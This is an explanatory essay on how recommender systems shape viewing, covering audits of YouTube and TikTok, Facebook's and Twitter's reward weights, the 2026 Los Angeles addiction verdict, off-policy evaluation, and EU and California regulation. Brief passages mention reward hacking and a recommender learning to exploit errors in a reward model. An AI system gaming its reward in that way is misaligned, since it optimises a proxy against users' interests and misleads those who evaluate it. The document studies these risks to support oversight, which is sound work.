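In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared bots with real viewers. A bot that clicks on every recommendation and ends up with extreme videos proves little by itself, because the viewer it imitates might have picked more extreme ones unaided. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 viewing histories, each of 120 YouTube videos. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and the other 93 came from the roughly 1% of histories that consisted mostly of far-right videos.

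For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. A control bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube decide. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and computed

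$$\text{preference}=y_{\text{user}}-y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the partisanship of what the control bot watched and $y_{\text{algorithm}}$ is the partisanship of what a recommendation-following bot watched. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far-right. If a viewer's own choices average 0.20 and the recommended videos average 0.12, the method attributes the difference of 0.08 to the viewer.

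For centrist histories, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's, and the gap grew with the number of far-right videos the viewer had watched. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap for the top-of-sidebar bot by about 0.003, so 30 more would widen it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation. The gap hardly changed as the bots watched more videos. Results were similar for far-left histories.

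A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops acting on an old interest. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The average homepage recommendation also became neutral in about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage adjusted more slowly, while the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

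Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender if anything moderates them. Their study is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not steadily push passive viewers towards the extremes. It doesn't apply to YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of "borderline" content, and outsiders can no longer test the earlier version. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the viewing histories came only from desktop computers.

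The "preference" in the formula may also reflect earlier recommendations. The control bot replays choices that a real person made on YouTube while seeing its recommendations. If years of recommendations had given that person a taste for far-right channels, the method would count the taste as the person's own. It estimates what the recommender contributes from a certain point onwards, and takes the viewer's tastes at that point as given.

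### Test accounts on TikTok

For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its technical partners registered TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds to test how quickly the feed responds to a teenager who lingers on sad videos. After five to six hours, almost half the videos that TikTok showed to automated accounts with an interest in mental health were related to that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as it showed to accounts without the interest. Researchers also ran accounts by hand and rewatched the mental-health videos they came across. Such videos made up more than half of those accounts' feeds after between 3 and 20 minutes.

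Amnesty repeated the manual test in France for *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), using three accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Within 15 to 20 minutes, mental health dominated all three feeds, and up to half the videos were sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

Three accounts are enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how many teenagers it happens to. A bot that rewatches every sad video also gives the recommender an unusually consistent signal, whereas a real 13-year-old might stop to watch a football clip. These results do not contradict the YouTube audit, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured what happened when an account stopped choosing for itself, while Amnesty's accounts went on choosing sad videos. A feed that learns from viewing can become more moderate for a passive viewer and still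 intensify for one who keeps responding.

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 audit experiments with accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, which watched about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. They trained each account on videos favouring one party. Republican-trained accounts then received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic-trained accounts did, and Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Differences in the videos' likes, views and shares did not explain the imbalance. The audit recorded only what TikTok showed, so it cannot establish whether the imbalance came from a deliberate decision or from something the system had learned from other users.

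### Whether the buttons worked

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used donated data to test YouTube's user controls. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), it recruited 22,722 volunteers, whose browser extension recorded more than 500 million recommendations. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and no feedback for the control group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

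| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls are designed not to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair point about the measure, since someone who dislikes one cookery video may still want others. But in 2022, users who clicked "dislike" on a video still got most of the similar videos they would have got otherwise. YouTube has had four years to change its system since then, so these percentages describe the system only as it was in 2022.

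### Facebook's points for comments

Auditors see what a system recommends but have to guess at its reward. Leaked and disclosed company documents sometimes include the reward formula and what staff thought it was doing.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later disclosed thousands of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the formula in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, a news story with two substantial, angry comments would have scored 60, more than a holiday photo with 50 likes.

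Facebook's own researchers worried about the results and wrote in one memo that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new formula.

The Polish estimate describes writers adapting to the formula, an effect that the randomised feed experiments do not measure. But it is a party's account of its own motives, and a party might find it convenient to blame Facebook for its own tone.

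The *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in the formula to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material. Users' level of activity did not fall, so at least this one term in the formula had not been increasing use.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are consistent with his statement, since they record a change in what circulated on Facebook but contain little evidence about whether readers' own wishes or opinions changed.

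### TikTok's documents

More than a dozen US attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal documents, and reporters could read the blacked-out passages because the state had redacted them improperly. Kentucky Public Radio and NPR published the contents in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

According to the complaint, TikTok had worked out that a user is likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers pointed out that some videos last only 8 seconds, so watching 260 could take less than 35 minutes, though longer videos would take more time. Like Pinterest's findings on saved Pins, the 260-video threshold presumably comes from a correlation, which doesn't show that the 260th video creates a habit.

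More direct evidence comes from TikTok's tests of its time-limit tool, which prompts teenagers after an hour of use. The tool reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The complaint also quotes staff who judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through press coverage.

Some employees had done informal audits. One followed several accounts that posted sad material and reported landing in a "negative" filter bubble within 20 minutes, about as fast as in Amnesty's manual tests. The employee had been in good spirits but said the experience made them sadder. This is one person's account of one occasion, but it describes an effect on mood that audits using bots can't measure.

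TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks" misleading quotations and takes outdated documents out of context, and it pointed to its safeguards for teenagers. Lawyers do choose passages that help their case, and outsiders can't read the rest of the documents to check. This selection affects the figures for the time-limit tool least, because they are measurements rather than opinions.

### The Los Angeles verdict

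A trial lets both sides question witnesses and put internal documents in context. The first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley or K.G.M., began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

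The jury decided against both remaining defendants. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors answered yes to each question:

- YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", and this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff.
- It knew, or should have known, that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this.
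- It failed to give an adequate warning, which a reasonable company would have given, and this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages. They awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes 70% of each award, or $4.2 million in total, and Google, which owns YouTube, owes the remaining $1.8 million. Two jurors told reporters that they had reached the total by considering what an average person might earn, what Kaley had been through and what work she can now do.

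The companies argued that the plaintiff's troubles had other causes. Their lawyers pointed to evidence that her mother had abused her and that her father had left when she was 3, and said that nobody had diagnosed her with any addiction. After the verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". In Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), Google's spokesman said that YouTube is a streaming platform and not a social media site.

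Meta has also disputed that social media addiction exists. Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026) quotes its lawyers arguing, in a separate federal case, that the standard manuals for diagnosing mental disorders do not recognise it. That is a reasonable ground for caution about the word "addiction", but a person can use an app compulsively even if psychiatrists have not agreed on a name for it. The Los Angeles jury decided only what had probably harmed one woman, so its verdict is not a finding about users in general.

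### How much of the case concerned recommendations

Kaley's lawyers blamed several features, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations. The jurors answered questions about the design or operation of the service as a whole, so their answers don't show whether they would have reached the same verdict if the recommender had been the only feature at issue.

The pretrial record contains more specific evidence about the other features. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court let the case go to a jury (*Minute Order*, 2025), partly because Kaley had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness, Bagot, had also described how autoplay makes a service more addictive. Meta and Google had asked Kuhl to rule separately on the harm from recommended content and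 curated feeds. She declined because California procedure does not allow a judge to dispose of one issue within a claim if the claim would survive without it.

The argument about recommendations was more general. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, the plaintiff's side argued that the system continuously selected material intended to hold her attention. Her lawyers also showed the jury that YouTube had set a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that his company does not design its platforms to maximise time spent. YouTube's viewing target is strong evidence of what the company wanted from its recommender, but it doesn't show what the recommender learned to do to Kaley.

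The features also work together, which makes it hard to divide the harm between them. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer deciding to watch it, infinite scroll removes a possible stopping point, the recommender chooses what comes next, and notifications can bring the viewer back. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay could make a session more moreish even if the videos were picked at random, and better-chosen videos could do so without autoplay. To separate these effects, a company would have to switch the features on and off independently for randomly chosen users, and the jury had no evidence from such an experiment.

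Kaley's testimony fits compulsive use better than a change in her tastes. She said bullying and other experiences online made her feel bad, but being away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. The jurors did not have to decide whether recommendations had changed what she wanted to watch.

### Editorial choice or defective product

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects the editorial choices of publishers. Critics of the verdict say that Kaley's lawyers evaded both protections by calling editorial choices a product defect. AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that the case treated Instagram and YouTube as badly designed goods rather than as services that convey protected speech.

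Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) supports the objection with a thought experiment. It argues that if a platform kept its scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications but lost the posts that make people want to continue, nobody would get addicted or sue, so the harm must come from the content. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in the article, adds that what social media services offer is other people's content. On this view, arranging that content is part of publishing it.

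EPIC, a privacy organisation, responds that platforms are products and that their makers should be held responsible for them, as the maker of a charger that starts a fire would be. Kuhl ruled on narrower grounds that endless scroll differs from a publisher's choice of what to include in a compilation, because it affects how people use the service whatever the content. She also noted that courts have refused to apply Section 230 to a claim merely because it would not have arisen without someone else's content.

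The thought experiment shows that harm requires content people want to see, but design may still contribute. If a teenager offered the same videos watches for one hour with autoplay off and three hours with it on, the design accounts for the other two hours. Kuhl's reply therefore works well for autoplay and scrolling.

This argument is weaker for recommendations, because a recommender decides which content a person sees, and the law protects newspaper editors who make similar decisions. The two may differ because an editor judges what deserves the front page, while a recommender trained on viewing time promotes whatever its user model predicts the user will watch. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that difference matters. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on which Meta relied, the majority treated a platform's curation under its own content standards as expression, but expressly set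 aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Large services usually combine the two, learning from clicks and also demoting material that breaks their rules.

Goldman raises further grounds for appeal in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*: product liability law developed around physical objects and physical injuries, and it is hard to prove what caused a young woman's distress when she had already been through trauma.

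### Appeals and settlements

Kuhl refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In her 26-page ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that YouTube's design features maximised engagement "to the point of creating addiction", regardless of content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content. Those instructions protect the verdict from the Section 230 defence, but they make it weaker evidence about recommenders, because jurors who had to ignore what the videos were about could hardly judge whether the system chose them badly.

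Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July, according to the Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them* (2026). A higher court could now decide whether Kuhl correctly distinguished design from content.

Other cases have led to settlements, which spare companies from having their engineers explain in open court how their recommenders work. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* reports that Meta agreed in August to settle nearly all the lawsuits that US states had brought against it, for up to $18 billion over ten years, and to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. According to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, the second Los Angeles trial over harm to individual users had only reached jury selection when Snap, the last defendant, settled with both plaintiffs.

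## Testing and supervising a system that keeps learning

The Los Angeles jury decided how two services had affected a woman who began using them as a child. Companies and regulators would like to learn about such effects sooner, ideally before a new recommender reaches anyone. At that stage, engineers can read the reward formula and its horizon, and they can estimate from old logs how often people will click on the new recommendations. They can predict far less about how a year of those recommendations will affect people, because that depends on long sequences of recommendations that no earlier system made.

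### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. It uses the same importance weights that YouTube and Kuaishou use in training. Suppose that, regardless of the user's history, the old policy recommends a cooking video 10% of the time and the new one would recommend one 50% of the time. Each logged response to a cooking video then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each response to anything else gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

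If users clicked on 30% of the cooking videos and 20% of the others, the estimated click rate under the new policy is

$$0.1\times5\times0.3+0.9\times0.56\times0.2\approx0.25$$

A log of 100,000 recommendations contains about 10,000 cooking videos, so this estimate is precise. But it treats each recommendation on its own. To learn what happens to people who see cooking videos again and again, engineers have to weight whole histories, and the weights for the separate steps multiply:

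$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

A history of ten cooking videos has a weight of $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. The new policy would produce such a history about once in a thousand sessions, while the old one produces it once in ten billion. The log will almost certainly contain no such history, in which case the estimate misses these users completely. If the log does contain one, that person's behaviour determines the estimate.

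Less extreme histories cause the same problem. The new policy would show at least five cooking videos in 62% of ten-video sessions, while the old policy did so in 0.16%. In a log of 10,000 sessions, about 16 sessions therefore have to represent most of what the new policy would do. A session with five cooking videos has a weight of about 165 and one with six has a weight of about 1,490, so one or two people can still change the estimate substantially. For an outcome that depends on all ten steps, a million logged sessions contain roughly as much information as 37 sessions under the new policy.

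Engineers can reduce this instability, but each method has a drawback. If they cap every weight at 100, no single session dominates the estimate, but the estimate moves back towards what users did under the old policy. If they weight each recommendation separately, as in the first calculation, no weight exceeds 5. But that method assumes that earlier recommendations don't affect later responses, so engineers can't use it to find out whether cooking videos change people's tastes.

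Another option is to train a model of users on the logs and test the new policy on it. Carroll and colleagues did this with artificial users. For the recommender that influenced those users most, the model's estimate was more than twice the true value. Such a model will predict the effect of ten cooking videos in a row even if nobody in the logs ever saw ten in a row, and that prediction looks as certain as any other.

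Small changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy showed cooking videos 11% of the time instead of 10%, no ten-step history would have a weight above 2.6. A company that changes its policy in small updates can check each one against its logs. But fifty small updates can add up to a large change, and each estimate covers only the latest update.

### What a live test can miss

An A/B test needs no weights, because real users respond to the new policy itself. However, it measures only the weeks it covers. Suppose a new version immediately raises viewing by 1%, but people tire of it and the effect falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. A two-week test would show a gain of almost 1%. By week ten the gain would be gone, and after a year people would be watching about 4% less than with the old version.

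Pinterest had a similar experience. Its first penalty for quickly abandoned Pins looked good until longer measurement showed that less frequent users were losing interest. Slow effects can also outlast their cause. In the Chinese sleep-reminder campaign, night use was still higher eight weeks after the change to the feed ended.

A long-running holdout is a random group of users who keep the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. If the company makes dozens of changes in a year and the holdout receives none of them, comparing the holdout with other users measures the combined effect of the changes, including effects too slow or too small for any single test to detect.

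Slow effects are often small, so the holdout has to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of people's daily viewing time is about equal to its average. On a service with 400 million daily users, a 1% holdout can then detect a difference of about 0.1%. On a service with a million users, a 1% holdout contains 10,000 people and can detect only differences of about 2% or more.

The old version is also hard to preserve. If it keeps retraining on everyone's data, the new version's effects spread to the holdout. If the company freezes it, it has no data on new videos and gets steadily worse, which makes the new version look better than it is. And if the new version does harm, 99% of users are exposed to it while the company waits for the holdout's result.

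### When the model retrains

A test result applies to the version engineers tested. If a recommender retrains every night, the version in use in June has had about 150 more rounds of training than the one that passed in January. A test before release usually measures a policy trained on an older system's data, and releasing the policy then changes the data it learns from. In Kuaishou's experiment with OneRec-V2, comments fell or rose depending on whether the training data included the system's own recommendations.

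Companies can watch for drift, meaning gradual change in what the system recommends or how users respond. Suppose the share of sad videos in teenagers' feeds rises from 4% to 9% in six months. The model may have changed, or the teenagers may be behaving differently. If the company has kept January's model and a sample of January's viewing histories, it can run both models on both sets of histories, with the same catalogue of videos:

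| | January's histories | June's histories |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 4% | 5% |
| June's model | 7% | 9% |

Here June's model recommends far more sad videos to a teenager with the same history, so most of the rise comes from retraining and a smaller part from changes in the histories. Even that smaller part may not reflect a change in the teenagers' tastes, because their histories depend on what the system showed them.

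A sensible approval would therefore cover the trained model, a permitted range of behaviour, and a procedure to follow if the system leaves that range. The company might promise to stop retraining and test again whenever sad videos exceed 6% of recommendations on January's histories. It has to choose in advance what to measure, so it will miss drift in anything it didn't think of. Outsiders can't run this check, because only the company has the old model, the histories and the power to assign users at random.

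### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document that would at least let outsiders read what the company planned to measure and what it found. Developers already publish "model cards", which describe a trained model's performance and intended uses, but Gilbert and colleagues think even a series of them is not enough for a system that changes during use. A Reward Report focuses on what the system optimises, why the designers chose that, and what has happened since.

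Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that such a document should follow:

- Control feedback is the system's reaction to what it observes, under rules that stay fixed. A recommender whose weights never change still responds to a longer viewing history.
- Behaviour feedback changes the rules themselves, for example through retraining.
- Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system. If a political party writes angrier posts because Facebook's formula favours them, the recommender has a different set of posts to choose from.

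Designers could in principle bring exogenous feedback into the training objective, but Gilbert and colleagues doubt this is feasible, because the system would need rich enough observations and a long enough horizon. They conclude that some of this feedback will always fall outside the reward, so people have to look for it and document what they find.

The document's six sections cover the system's basic details, the intent behind its objective, its place among institutions and stakeholders, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. In the section on intent, designers list the measures that make up the reward, those they monitor but have left out of the reward and why, and any known cases of reward hacking. In the maintenance section, they state how often they will revise the report and which events will force an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit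 or a demand for an audit from a stakeholder group with the power to make one.

For a video feed, the designers might write that the reward counts viewing time and likes for one video at a time, and that they also monitor teenagers' use after midnight. They might commit to a review if that use rises by 5%. The changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues call the main difference from other documentation, would record each change to the reward formula, the reason for it and what followed. A typical entry would be Facebook's decision to stop giving points for angry reactions, which the public learned about from leaked documents.

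*Reward Reports* includes worked examples for a film recommender, a game-playing program, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The questions for BlenderBot 3 include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its operation. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the idea as documentation written before release. The later version suits recommenders better because much of what matters about them emerges once people are using them.

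However, the company writes its own report, and the format gives readers no way to check it. The reliability of a changelog entry such as "no effect on wellbeing" depends on the quality of the test behind it.

### What published code reveals

Source code is harder to embellish than a report. In March 2023, Twitter published much of its ranking code, along with the points it then gave each type of response to a tweet. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. The system multiplied each value by the predicted chance of that response and added up the results. A 2% chance of a reply added 0.27 points, slightly more than the 0.25 points from a 50% chance of a like. The public could now see that the formula favoured tweets that start conversations, including arguments.

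Twitter did not publish the trained network's weights or its training data, so nobody outside the company could calculate the predicted chances for a real tweet. Even with the weights, they would have needed the user's history, because two people with identical tastes and identical software can end up with different feeds, as they did with the two-topic learner. Published code can help show what a system is rewarded for, and sometimes over what horizon, but not what the system has learned to do or whether its users have changed. The company can also change the points the next day.

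In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it receives a goal without instructions on how to reach it (which they call underspecification), it affects the world directly, it pursues goals and it plans over long periods. A recommender trained with a long horizon has all four to some degree. Chan and colleagues expect such systems to cause harms that are spread across society or slow to appear, and a two-week test is most likely to miss these harms. They insist that the people who build and run a system remain responsible for it even when it is called an agent.

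### Duties under the Digital Services Act

European law assigns that responsibility to the company. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to those risks. They must also do so before introducing functions likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Independent auditors review each platform's compliance every year.

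The yearly assessment suits a service that changes in large, visible steps. Retraining changes a recommender every day without adding any functions, so a company could argue that it needs no new assessment before the next yearly one. The recommender's behavior could then drift in a harmful direction for months while the company still met the assessment schedule.

The DSA also entitles users to at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Users can therefore leave a feed that has learned the wrong things about them, but switching may not undo the feed's earlier influence, as the 2023 experiment on X suggests.

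### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission enforces these rules on the largest platforms, and it issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, July and November 2026. The July findings concerned the protection of minors. In February, the Commission objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). After studying TikTok's internal data and documents and its published risk assessments, the Commission found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

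The European Commission also thought that TikTok's time-management tools had little effect because they were too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own test figures, cited in Kentucky's complaint, are consistent with this. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform.

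The European Commission's findings of 6 November concern the recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image and the exposure is endless and repeated.

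SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the Commission's criticism of TikTok's safeguards. Measures to diversify the feed do not sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. And pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. The Commission proposes four changes:

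- rely more on users' explicit preferences
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm people's wellbeing even if each video follows the rules. It uses "dispersion models" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It also rates a broad category of risks together, including dangerous challenges and contact with other users, as "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them.

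TikTok supports the lower rating partly with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, removal figures don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people adopted its user controls, but not how the controls changed their feeds. Isola argues that safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of recommendations. This standard is more useful than counting tools, and TikTok could apply it using its own logs.

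According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok did not specify in its statement which claims it considered wrong. Neither the Commission's announcement nor Amnesty's tests establish how many users end up in a rabbit hole.

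The case was still open in November 2026. SCL explains that TikTok can respond to the findings and that the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### A reward formula without viewing time

The proposal to drop viewing time would change what a feed shows. Suppose a feed scores a user's interest in a topic by giving 1 point for every 30 seconds of viewing, 3 for a like and −5 for "not interested". A girl watches twenty dieting videos for 30 seconds each and presses "not interested" twice. The topic scores $20-10=10$, so the feed keeps showing it. Without viewing time, the topic would score −10 and the feed would drop it.

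If she had liked four of the videos and never pressed the button, the topic would score 12 even without viewing time. The Commission's example of a rabbit hole includes a user who likes videos about weight loss as well as one who only watches them. Removing viewing time from the score would therefore help people who linger on something against their better judgement, but not people who ask for material that harms them. Limiting repetition would help those users more.

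Engineers would also have to decide what to train the system on instead. In OneRec-V2, for example, all positive rewards depend on viewing time, so without it only the penalties for rejected videos would remain, and the system could learn what to avoid but not what to recommend.

Likes are the obvious replacement, but users give few of them, so the system learns from them slowly. Suppose a user likes 2% of videos on one topic and 3% on another. The system needs about 2,000 videos on each topic to tell the two rates apart reliably. If she watches 50% of the videos on one topic to the end and 60% on the other, about 200 of each are enough. A feed that learned only from likes would take much longer to adapt to her and would show her more generally popular videos. Many people would find it duller. But the change is meant to slow adaptation for users such as a 13-year-old who lingers on sad videos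 without pressing anything.

People might press the buttons more if they knew it mattered, as participants did in the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues. A redesigned feed may therefore receive more explicit feedback than existing logs suggest.

Every other replacement is a proxy with its own faults. Ranking by comments promotes posts that make people angry, as Facebook found. A platform could ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad to have watched a video, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. That comes closer to users' judgement on reflection, but the recommender could learn to exploit errors in the prediction, as Kuaishou's engineers feared with their reward model. Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see produced a calmer but more one-sided feed.

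A platform could also treat a user's explicit request as a fixed limit, whatever else she does. For example, the feed might show at most one video in a hundred on a topic she has rejected, however long she watches those videos. The rest of the formula could then be imperfect without overriding her request.

The wording of any final order will also matter, because viewing time can be used to estimate a user's interests, to calculate the reward, or to help managers choose which version to release. If TikTok removed it from the algorithm but kept releasing whichever version had the longest sessions, the company would still be selecting for viewing time, much like the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

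Regular testing could catch this. After each major retraining, TikTok could use test accounts to linger on ten sad videos and press "not interested", then count the sad videos among the next hundred. It could also randomly assign real users to feeds that do or don't use viewing time as a signal, and ask both groups how they feel about their feeds.

### California's law on feeds for minors

California has restricted personalised feeds without waiting for evidence about a particular company's algorithm. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that uses information about a user or their device to select or rank what other users have posted or shared. If a service knows that a user is a minor, it may provide such a feed only with a parent's verifiable consent. It must also let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default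 limit of an hour a day. From 2027, services must take steps to find out which users are minors.

The law exempts posts that a user has explicitly requested, such as posts from a creator they chose. Like the Commission's proposals, it lets a system use explicit preferences but restricts what the system infers from behaviour.

Google, Meta and TikTok argued that these rules violate their freedom of speech, and asked a federal judge, Edward Davila, to block them. He refused on 5 August 2026. The companies had said their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find this content interesting. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Davila calls a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting,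 because they leave that to a prediction from the user's data.

The companies also pointed out that their employees had chosen engagement as the objective, but this did not persuade Davila. He adopted a comparison in which a company decides to show people "blank" because they will probably like it, and an algorithm fills in the blank. The company shows someone a series of cat videos because that person will probably like them, not because its board thinks cats are good. But when a company bans nudity or hate speech, its staff fill in the blank themselves, and that is editorial judgement.

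Davila's distinction closely matches the one between a reward formula, which people write, and an effective objective, which emerges for each user. The comparison with a mirror is less accurate, because a mirror doesn't change the person in front of it, and recommenders might. The experiments on feeds test whether they do, but Davila's argument doesn't depend on the result. If a feed changed a teenager's tastes without anyone at the company intending it, the company would still not be expressing an opinion.

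Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. One could also argue that reward formulas contain value judgements, as Kuaishou's published table of points for notifications does. Davila could answer that such a table scores what users do, not what the videos say. That answer works for a formula based only on clicks and viewing time, but less well if a company also rewards quality or accuracy, because someone then has to decide which content deserves the points.

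The ruling is also provisional, since Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he refused to suspend the law during their appeal. The companies then asked the appeals court to block it. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state replied in October, arguing that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children.

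California has passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, it bars platforms from giving users under 16 an addictive feed or autoplay. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November, arguing among other things that the law overrides parents' choices. They also say that personalised recommendations help young people find videos suited to their age better than a feed without any personal data would. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers told a federal judge on 3 December that California would not voluntarily delay enforcement.
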